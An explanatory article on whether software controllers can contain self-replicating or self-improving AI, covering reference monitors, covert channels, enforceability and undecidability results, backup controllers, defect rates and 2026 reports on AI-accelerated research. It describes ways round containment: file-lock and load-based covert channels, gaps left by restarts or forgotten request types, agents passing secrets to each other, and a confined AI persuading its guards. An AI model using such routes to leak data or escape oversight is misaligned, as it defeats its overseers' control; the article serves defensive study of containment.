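# Can control software be reliable enough to contain self-replicating or self-improving systems?

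## What does it mean for software to contain another system?

In computing, containment means keeping a system's effects within stated limits, whatever the system computes. Software usually enforces these limits. Web browsers run the code on each page in a compartment with no access to the user's files. Cloud providers run many customers' programs on the same machines without letting one read another's memory, and AI companies test models in restricted environments. The software that imposes the limits is the *controller*, and the program or AI system it limits is the *contained system*.

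A *self-replicating system* can make working copies of itself, as computer worms have done since the 1980s. A *self-improving system* changes its own code, its parameters (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves) or its successor to become more capable. If an ordinary program escapes its controller, someone can usually stop the program and repair the controller. If a self-replicating system escapes even once, there may be copies on machines that have no controller. How reliable a controller must be therefore depends on what it contains, and it is an open question whether software can be reliable enough for self-replicating or self-improving systems.

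### A program that may read but not connect

Suppose a company runs a program that is allowed to read a data store but not to open network connections. The program cannot directly access the disk or the network hardware, so it has to send requests to the operating system. A controller of 10,000 lines of code checks each request, allowing the reads and blocking the connections.

The *specification* is the statement of what the controller must do, and engineers test the code against it or prove that the code meets it. Here it requires the controller to deliver every read of the data store and never let the program open a connection. The ban on connections is a *safety property*, a requirement that some bad event never happens, so any violation happens at a definite moment. The specification also has to require reads, because a controller that blocked every request would satisfy the ban but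 be useless.

Suppose that the operating system accepts two forms of connection request, a common one and an obsolete one, and that the controller's programmers forgot the obsolete one. The controller then has a *defect*, an error present in the software whether or not it ever has an effect. A *failure* is an event in which the software does not do what is required of it. One occurs when the program sends the obsolete request and a connection opens. Blocking a permitted read would also be a failure, but a harmless one, and safety engineers count dangerous failures separately.

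The *failure rate* is the number of failures to expect per hour of operation. Software does not wear out, and the same code normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same internal state. Its failure rate therefore measures how often inputs that trigger a defect turn up in use. An accounting program might never send the obsolete request, but a program that tried every request it could construct might send it within a minute. The controller's failure rate would then be far higher, even though its code was the same.

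The 10,000 lines are only part of the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold, including hardware and tools. In the example, it also includes the part of the operating system that routes requests to the controller, the compiler that turned the controller's source code into machine instructions, and the processor. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) lists what can still go wrong after someone has checked a design mathematically, including a poor compiler and altered microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

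A controller can meet its specification exactly and still let data out. For example, another program on the same machine might have network access and forward messages for any program that sends a request. If the specification doesn't cover messages between programs, the controller will let them through. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?").

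### How engineers state "reliable enough"

Containment usually means keeping the rate of failure below some limit. For large passenger aircraft, for example, regulators require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

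Much of the rest of industry works to IEC 61508, an international standard from the late 1990s for safety systems that contain programmable electronics. According to Ladkin, earlier practice was to look for everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it, and the new idea was to put a number on the risk and reduce it until it was acceptable. The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Hardware at SIL 1, the lowest, should run for between 100,000 and 1 million hours per dangerous failure, and each level above is ten times stricter. The table gives the bands for equipment in continuous operation. Its last column converts them into the chance of at least one dangerous failure in ten years of nonstop running, if the rate stays constant.

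| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 8.4% to 58% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.87% to 8.4% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.09% to 0.87% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.009% to 0.09% |

The bands apply to random hardware failures, such as a component burning out. They don't cover software failures, which all come from design and which the standard classes as "systematic". Ladkin reports general agreement that a risk-based method needs an acceptable failure rate for software too. The 2010 version of the standard doesn't include one, because nobody knew well how to evaluate it, and testing cannot supply the evidence at the levels that matter. Instead, the standard mostly sets requirements for how a team develops its software. Ladkin objects that nobody has reliably shown that a good process causes a good product.

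Some industries also cap the reliability an engineer may claim. According to Ladkin, applicants seeking approval for a system in British nuclear power may not claim a probability below 10⁻⁵ per operating hour for common-cause faults, which disable a system and its backup together. The cap reflects the limits of the evidence. A system may well be more reliable than the cap implies, but its builders are not allowed to assume so.

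### A budget for losses that nobody can undo

A failure rate is a useful measure for losses that people can learn from. After an airliner crashes, investigators look for the cause, operators change the rest of the fleet, and the rate comes down. If the loss is irreversible, only the first failure matters, because there is no later chance to do better. It is then sensible to start with the total probability of failure that people would accept over the whole time the controller runs, and to calculate the hourly rate from that.

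With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of at least one failure in T hours is

P = 1 − e^(−λT).

Ten years of continuous running is 87,600 hours. If people will accept a 1% chance of failure over that time, then λ = −ln(0.99) / 87,600, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. This is at the strict end of SIL 2, which engineers routinely require of hardware. It is also about ninety times lower than the lowest figure the British nuclear industry accepts in claims about common-cause faults.

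The requirement gets stricter as the number of installations grows. Suppose that 10,000 sites each run such a controller and that a failure at any one of them would cause the same irreversible loss. To keep the total risk over ten years at 1%, each controller's failure rate could be no more than about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, which is about ninety times stricter than the aviation target. If every controller exactly met the aviation target instead, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in the sites' combined 876 million hours of operation over ten years would be about 58%.

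The 10,000 copies don't fail independently, because they run the same code and share every defect. Their failures therefore cluster, which can bring the chance of at least one failure below 58%. Dividing the budget by 10,000 is still the cautious rule, because the chance that at least one site fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. An engineer would need evidence of how the failures cluster to use a looser figure.

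Engineering does not settle whether 1% is the right total risk, and many people would want far less for a catastrophe. The allowed failure rate also depends on the length of time, and over a century it drops to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a single controller. Over unlimited time, no constant rate above zero is low enough, because failure eventually becomes certain.

### Why the question is practical in late 2026

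On November 10, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires the company to observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with automated research plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

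Outside evidence had come out five days earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that its researchers attribute much of the change to help from AI. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for the estimate, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively puts AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. Outsiders can check little of this, since METR's *Independent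 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Researchers disagree about whether Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She argues that researchers' labor is only one input to progress, alongside computing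 power for training and experiments, so a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, perhaps tenfold, though she calls that number very uncertain.

People at Anthropic still direct the research, but AI agents that write code and run experiments for the next model fit part of the definition of a self-improving system. They work on Anthropic's own computers, where software controls much of what they can access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things, including how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems. In its filing, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of the work.

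### The main positions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that the most anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", and that partial safety is not enough where human extinction is possible. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract his reasoning from a podcast interview. One step in that reasoning is that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more. *Why They Disagree* also compares his reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable. It finds that both men consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about matters such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people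 could recover from a failure.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want hardware that runs code only if it comes with a proof of its safety that a machine can check, and they expect AI to write both the code and the proofs.

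Many engineers who work on verification value proof but distrust the word "guaranteed". Ladkin wants safety standards to demand rigorous demonstrations at every step from requirements to machine code, yet warns that the requirements may be wrong and that the proven design may not be the one in the product. Russell and colleagues state the condition logically: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the system's behavior satisfies certain requirements. They add that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. Tegmark co-wrote that paper and knows the condition well. He and Omohundro differ from the engineers in how far they expect people to be able to meet it.

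## What can a controller enforce on a program it cannot predict?

The 10,000-line controller in the running example checks each request as the program makes it, so it does not need to predict what the program will do next. This approach dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force's defenses at the time mostly kept outsiders away from the machine and did little to stop a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program.

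### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that advised the Air Force. The panel's central idea was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". A program without a "write" entry for a file cannot change that file, whatever it computes.

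Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. The system must always invoke it, it must be tamperproof, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements itself. The mechanism must be small because somebody has to establish that it works correctly in every case.

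Commercial systems of the time failed all three. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but to read from a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and test teams had already broken into it.

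At 10,000 lines, the controller in the running example does much better on size. It is in the same range as seL4, an operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved that it isolates programs from one another. But being small doesn't guarantee that a controller meets the other two demands. This one fails the first, because the obsolete connection request that the programmers forgot gets through without an effective check. Anderson also assumed that the hardware works and left some matters outside the concept, including how the system identifies its users and who can physically reach the machine.

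### The confinement problem

A reference monitor controls which data a program can access, but a program allowed to read a secret may still pass it to someone who is not. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The *confinement problem* is to run any such program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except the customer. Wrong answers are evidence of a faulty program, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

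An obvious way for a confined program to leak data is to write it to a file that the program's owner can read. It can also leak data without writing anything, using only operations that the access list permits. Many operating systems stop one program from opening a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program can therefore signal a 1 by opening a harmless file for reading and a 0 by closing it, while a cooperating program outside repeatedly tries to open the same file for writing and records whether it succeeds. Lampson described a version that used two more files as clocks to keep the programs in step while they transmitted a stream of bits.

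Lampson introduced the term *covert channel* for a path that nobody intended for transferring information. His example was a program that varies how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, while the accomplice measures how fast the rest of the system runs. Other programs disturb the signal, but codes from information theory can still get a message through as long as the effect isn't zero. Security engineers now count the file-lock trick as a covert channel too.

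Total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program, would solve the problem. Lampson called this "quite impractical" because even ordinary input and output involve calls to the operating system. He proposed letting the customer specify the program's visible behavior in advance, including its speed. The operating system would enforce this by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. The overhead could be high, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage might prefer to limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, replied in 1975 that designers could close the other kinds of channel with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

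A rate limit protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a program would need the ten years of the running example to leak about 39 megabytes, but it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes. The limit also applies only to channels that somebody has found, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

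### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

The ban on connections in the running example is a safety property. The requirement that the controller eventually deliver every read is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. An observer can never declare this requirement violated, because a read that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive in the next minute.

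A run of a program is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. A requirement on runs is a safety property if, for every run that breaks it, there is some number i such that every run with the same first i steps also breaks it. Nothing that happens after those steps can repair the violation. A requirement is a liveness property if every finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies it.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a mechanism observes a single run, so whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run and not on others the program might have made. The mechanism also cannot see future steps, so the policy cannot allow an unacceptable partial run on the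 grounds that later steps would make it acceptable, because the program might stop before taking them. Finally, the mechanism must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that only watches and halts can enforce only safety properties.

The converse does not hold, because such a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that no user waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting does prevent a violation. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, later corrected problems in the earlier account of monitors and analyzed what a mechanism can enforce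 if it may rewrite a program before running it.

Lampson's problem is an example of what the result excludes. Suppose a program reads an employee's salary and then publishes the number 7. Whether it has leaked anything depends on what it would have published if the salary had been different, but the monitor can observe only the actual run. Confidentiality in this sense is therefore not a safety property, so a monitor cannot enforce it exactly. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter safety property that rules out the leak, but this also forbids some harmless runs.

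### "No sending after reading the secret file"

Schneider illustrates such a stricter rule with an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state according to its input. Suppose the program in the running example may now send messages, but only until it reads a secret file. The controller needs two states, "not read" and "read", and starts in "not read". Reading the secret file moves it to "read", and no action moves it back. The controller allows every action in "not read" and everything except sending in "read".

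| Step | Action the program attempts | State before | Controller's response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a request for exchange rates | Not read | Allow | Not read |
| 2 | Read a public file | Not read | Allow | Not read |
| 3 | Read the secret file | Not read | Allow | Read |
| 4 | Calculate a total | Read | Allow | Read |
| 5 | Send the message "finished" | Read | Halt the program before it sends | – |

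The controller stores a single bit about the past, which is enough for any program, from a short script to the largest AI model. The message at step 5 may well have been harmless, but the program could also have chosen its wording or timing to encode part of the file. The controller doesn't have to determine which, because the rule stops all messages.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions that closely resemble Anderson's requirements. The controller must be able to stop the program, the program must not be able to change the controller's state, and every relevant action must reach the controller. The third is the hardest to meet. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that the definition of "send" must cover them all. If the programmers again leave out the obsolete connection request, the program can read the file and use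 that request to leak the file's contents while the automaton remains in a permitted state. The automaton also does not detect a program that signals by varying its load on the processor.

Restarting the program creates another gap. A fresh copy of the automaton begins in "not read", but the program may have saved notes on the secret file during its previous run and could now send them. For this reason, Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. If the program needs such a memory, the controller has to keep its own record of whether the program has read the file for as long as that memory lasts.

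Schneider shows that two monitors running side by side enforce both of their policies, so engineers can build a complicated policy out of simple ones. But Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that AI agents that are provably safe separately can behave unsafely as a group. For example, one agent might be allowed to read a secret file but not to send data outside the system, while another might be allowed to send data but not to read the file. If the two can exchange messages, the first can pass the secret to the second, which can send it out without either agent breaking its own rule.

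### Why no program can judge every other program

A controller could also inspect each program before it runs and admit only the harmless ones, but mathematics limits what inspection can determine. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a predictor always answered this correctly. One could then write a program G that takes any program's code as input, uses the predictor to find out whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. When G receives its own code, it stops if the predictor answers that it will run forever, and runs forever if the predictor answers that it will stop. The predictor is wrong about G either way, so no perfect predictor can exist.

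Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the limit to behavior in general. It states that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is longer than 10,000 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. Their proof has four steps.

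1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm can always determine whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, performs some harmful action.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem for every program and input, which is impossible, so no such procedure as Harm exists.

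The proof assumes a precise definition of harm, which is itself difficult to produce. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proof to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Since no procedure can make that prediction in every case, they conclude that containment is incomputable.

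Others have presented the result more strongly. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, uses the proof as one of five arguments that complete containment is fundamentally impossible. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. Undecidability is a strong argument against full prediction, but a controller can limit a program's effects without predicting its actions.

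### What undecidability leaves possible

The proof applies to a procedure that must judge every program correctly. Even Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence, notes that it holds "only for arbitrary programs". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues mainly that engineers study particular programs, which they can write so that others can check them. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) also concludes that people may be able to build AI systems with provably good behavior, despite the lack of a general test. It recommends designing systems that always halt, which makes questions about their behavior decidable, though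 the answer may be that a system is unsafe.

CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. That describes current systems less well than it might have in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson model an agent as a fixed language model connected to a general-purpose computer, and prove that no procedure can correctly decide, for every such agent, whether it is safe. In their construction, an agent runs a harmless tool and then runs a dangerous program if the tool finishes, so deciding whether the agent is safe requires deciding whether the tool will finish. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but it is still among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

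A controller can often enforce a limit on a program without predicting what the program will do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. An inspector who wanted to certify the program as harmless would first have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists and was still an open problem in November 2026. A reference monitor on the safe's lock does not need that proof, because it can refuse the program's attempt to open the safe if the search ever succeeds.

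Like removing the network card, limiting resources requires no prediction. A controller can allow a program one gigabyte of memory and an hour of processor time, and enforce both limits by counting. The halting problem is then irrelevant, because the controller will stop the program after an hour even if it would never have stopped by itself. Predicting the outcome is harder, even with a time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always correct must take about as long as running the program for the whole time allowed.

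A controller that does have to judge programs in advance can reject every program that doesn't come with evidence of good behavior that the controller can check. If the check is sound, the controller's only errors are refusals of harmless programs, and undecidability guarantees that there will always be some. Pérez-Acle shows that any correct list of rules n bits long leaves out some acceptable program of about the same length. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the checker suggest that typical programs rarely cause this difficulty. This result is less reassuring when the contained system writes the programs and may have a reason to write difficult ones.

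Alfonseca and colleagues have therefore ruled out only a controller that blocks everything harmful and nothing else. They accept that approximate methods could make the error rate in judging harm arbitrarily small, though never zero. Their more serious objection to restriction is the practical one that a machine restricted enough to verify would be no use for the problems people want a superintelligent machine to solve, such as epidemics and climate change. Computability theory does not settle whether they are right, since that depends on how much useful work a system can do within limits that software can enforce.

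### A simple backup for a complex controller

A controller can safely halt a program that only reads data, but halting one that is flying an aircraft would be disastrous. In such cases, engineers can use a backup that takes over from the complex program. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex program that nobody has fully verified does the work most of the time. A simple controller runs beside it, performing less well but small enough to verify. A switch selects which of the two is in command.

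The switch relies on a *recovery region*, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety. Before passing on a command from the complex program, the switch checks whether the system would remain in that region. If not, the simple controller takes over. Engineers need to understand the simple controller, the switch and the machine's physical behavior, but they can treat the complex program as unpredictable.

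The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system applies the same principle to a human pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system repeatedly calculates how the aircraft would recover from its current position and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted when it is almost too late to recover, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control, without needing to determine why the pilot did not react.

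This design needs a known safe state and enough time to reach it. If t is the time left before the harm occurs, the takeover must happen while

t > (time to detect the danger and switch) + (time to recover).

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 meters per second and would lose 300 meters of height while pulling up. If detection and switching can take half a second, they must begin at least 350 meters above the ground. A larger margin would be safer but would interrupt more of the low flying that fighter pilots do on purpose.

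Both conditions are harder to meet for an AI agent that works on computers. If all of its changes stay on one machine, engineers can back up the machine beforehand and restore it afterward. But they cannot recall a sent email or a published password. The recovery time for such actions is effectively infinite, so the controller has to block them in advance, as an ordinary reference monitor does. Sometimes the safe state is unclear. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could do more damage than letting it finish. Engineers also have no instrument that measures how close an agent is to causing harm, as an altimeter measures how close an aircraft is to the ground.

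### Isolation and usefulness

Each of these methods becomes more reliable as the contained system is given fewer permissions. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) sort containment measures by how much they burden the developers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as intelligent as a human or more so. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or its development, and heavy containment severely reduces the system's usefulness. At the time, they thought light containment was all that researchers needed or would adopt, but that it would probably not be enough for systems that had been shown to improve themselves.

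Isolation also tends to weaken in everyday use. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers working on an offline computer may connect it to a network to get around a technical problem. In role-playing experiments they describe, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its guards to release it, although the guards had a financial incentive to refuse. Others have repeated the result. A guard who can open the container is part of the trusted computing base, and no one can verify a guard the way they verify code.

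An extreme form of heavy containment allows the system to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. A controller can enforce this limit exactly. Ten questions with four options each allow 4¹⁰ possible sets of answers, about a million, so the answers can carry at most 20 bits, far too few to transmit a copy of a large program. But a wrong answer could still cause a catastrophe, for example if operators ask whether a new reactor design is safe and believe the answer.

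Most uses of AI need far more output than that, and people read the output to act on it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A controller can limit how much text reaches a reader, delay it, or withhold it until a second person approves, but it cannot control how either person judges the text.

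## How many errors remain in carefully built software?

A reference monitor or backup controller helps only if its code is correct. Reviews and tests catch most programming mistakes, but the rest remain in the released product. Engineers express these errors as a *defect density*, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. For carefully built software, published densities are mostly between 0.04 and 1.

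### What people have counted

Trustworthy averages for ordinary commercial code are hard to find. The consultant Capers Jones has published some widely quoted ones. DevelopSense, a website about software testing, compared the tables of US averages in his presentations from 2000, 2010, 2012 and 2013, and every figure was the same. Real measurements would be very unlikely to stay the same for thirteen years.

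*Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) reports that in 2004 Ladkin and three colleagues who work on critical systems agreed that good practice at the time delivered software with less than one defect per thousand lines. Ordinary teams presumably do worse. In a 90,000-line Fortran program that Basili and Perricone described in 1984, the smallest modules had 16 errors per thousand lines, according to the blog Shape of Code.

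Anyone can inspect the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, so outsiders can count its errors. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) describes running twelve automatic checkers over 21 versions of the kernel. Each checker looked for breaches of one rule, such as the rule against using memory that the program has already given back. The checkers found 1,025 bugs, of which the researchers confirmed 586 by hand. The confirmed bugs come to 0.37 per thousand lines, based on the 1.6 million lines of the newest version. Many people were already using this released code, and bugs of these kinds stayed in it for an average of 1.8 years before someone fixed them.

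*Faults in Linux 2.6* (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) continued the count for later versions. The operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser reproduces pages from the team's earlier report in his lecture slides *Formal Verification and seL4* (2021). Between 2004 and 2010, the number of these faults stayed roughly level while the kernel grew, so the fault rate fell. Heiser still found the improvement disappointing because a program can detect such errors automatically.

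IBM was responsible for supplying "error-free" flight software for the Space Shuttle (Spector and Gifford, *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*). The team kept formal reports on errors that could have killed the crew, and sorted them by when each error entered the software and when it was found. According to Orr (2015), the team focused on errors in versions released to a test laboratory and to the crew's training simulator. Some of those versions were released before verification was complete, so an error in "released" software did not necessarily fly on a mission. Most of the errors that normal verification caught after release posed no risk to a crew.

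The lowest defect densities come from Praxis High Integrity Systems, a British company that works in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada that tools can analyze rigorously. Ladkin reports 0.22 defects per thousand lines for SHOLIS, a 27,000-line system that advises on helicopter landings on ships, and 0.04 for a 100,000-line security project for the Mondex smart card. That is about six defects in SHOLIS and four in the Mondex project.

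| Code | Who counted | What counted as a defect | Stage | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good practice, 2004 | Ladkin and three colleagues, by agreement | Any defect | Delivered | Under 1 |
| Linux kernel, 2001 | Chou and colleagues | Breaches of twelve coding rules | Released and in use | 0.37 |
| C code written to Les Hatton's "Safer C" rules | Hatton | Failures, as Ladkin reports them | Not stated | 0.24 |
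| SHOLIS, 1997 | Praxis | Defects the company recorded | Delivered | 0.22 |
| Mondex, 1999 | Praxis | Defects the company recorded | Delivered | 0.04 |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Error density depends on which lines are counted. Hatton counts only executable lines, but Praxis counts all source lines, including comments and the annotations that SPARK tools read. If half the lines in SHOLIS were comments or annotations, it would have 0.44 errors per thousand lines of working code, almost twice Hatton's figure. Error density also depends on which modules are included. The Fortran program's small modules had 16 errors per thousand lines overall, but 65 if modules with no known errors are left out.

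The counts also do not cover the same mistakes. In the running example, the programmers forgot an obsolete form of connection request. None of the twelve Linux checkers would have detected this omission, because the code the programmers did write breaks none of the checkers' rules. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that poor code can pass for good code if it lacks the errors they looked for.

The largest differences in error counts come from how hard people look. The developers of seL4, the small operating-system core mentioned earlier, found 16 bugs through what Heiser calls shallow testing of its 8,700 lines of C. While proving the code correct, they found 460 more: 160 in the C code, 150 in the design and 150 in the specification. Testing thus found about 1.8 bugs per thousand lines, while the proof work found about 18 per thousand in the C code. The developers removed these bugs, so 18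 is not the density of the finished core, but it shows how much light testing can miss. Proofs written by AI have since exposed defects in other software.

All the densities are therefore best read as lower bounds. Martyn Thomas (2021), one of the colleagues who agreed on Ladkin's figure, points out that many defects come to light only in use, or never, so development records don't give the defect density of delivered code. A low count may be due to careful programming or to a cursory search for defects.

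In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield describe experiments on a program of just over 10,000 lines, written for the European Space Agency, whose known faults earlier researchers had documented. For comparison they used a version without any of those faults, but it still crashed in about 1% of test cases, and they could not identify the cause.

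### How many defects a 10,000-line controller would have

A Poisson model converts a density into a probability. It assumes that defects fall independently, each line having the same small chance of containing one. If m is the expected number of defects, then the chance of exactly k defects is

P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!,

and the chance of none is e^(−m). At 0.1 defects per thousand lines, the controller has m = 0.1 × 10 = 1 expected defect. The chance of none is e^(−1), or 37%, the chance of exactly one is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The density of 5 in the table is an assumption for less careful work.

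| Defects per thousand lines | Expected defects in the controller | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1 (good practice) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.22 (SHOLIS) | 2.2 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.04 (Mondex) | 0.4 | 67% |

Defects are not independent, because a programmer who misunderstands a rule tends to break it repeatedly, and programmers copy code along with its mistakes. Excluding the most common kind of error, Chou and colleagues found 380 errors in 243 files of the newest kernel they studied, or about 1.6 per affected file. If the controller's defects came in groups of that size, one expected defect would mean 0.64 expected groups, and the chance of having no defects would rise from 37% to 53%. At 5 defects per thousand lines, clustering makes no practical difference, because the chance of having none is still about one in 10¹⁴.

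To have a 99% chance of no defects, the controller would need a defect density of about 0.001 per thousand lines, or one per million. That is forty times lower than the Mondex figure, which includes only known defects. An engineer can't reach that density through defect counting and careful coding, but a controller with defects can still be reliable if they rarely cause failures in operation.

### How often a defect causes a failure

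A program's defect count alone doesn't determine how often it fails. Defects vary enormously in how often they take effect, as Littlewood and Strigini (2000) note in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. Suppose that one controller has 50 defects, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running, and that another has a single defect that causes a failure once a month. The first controller fails about once a century, and the second fails 1,200 times as often.

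Edward Adams of IBM analyzed design errors that customers reported in the company's software from 1975 through 1980, and published the results in 1984. According to Ladkin's summary, a third of the reports concerned faults expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. IBM learned of such faults within a few years because many customers were running the same software. Across 10,000 machines, a fault that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation will cause about two failures a year.

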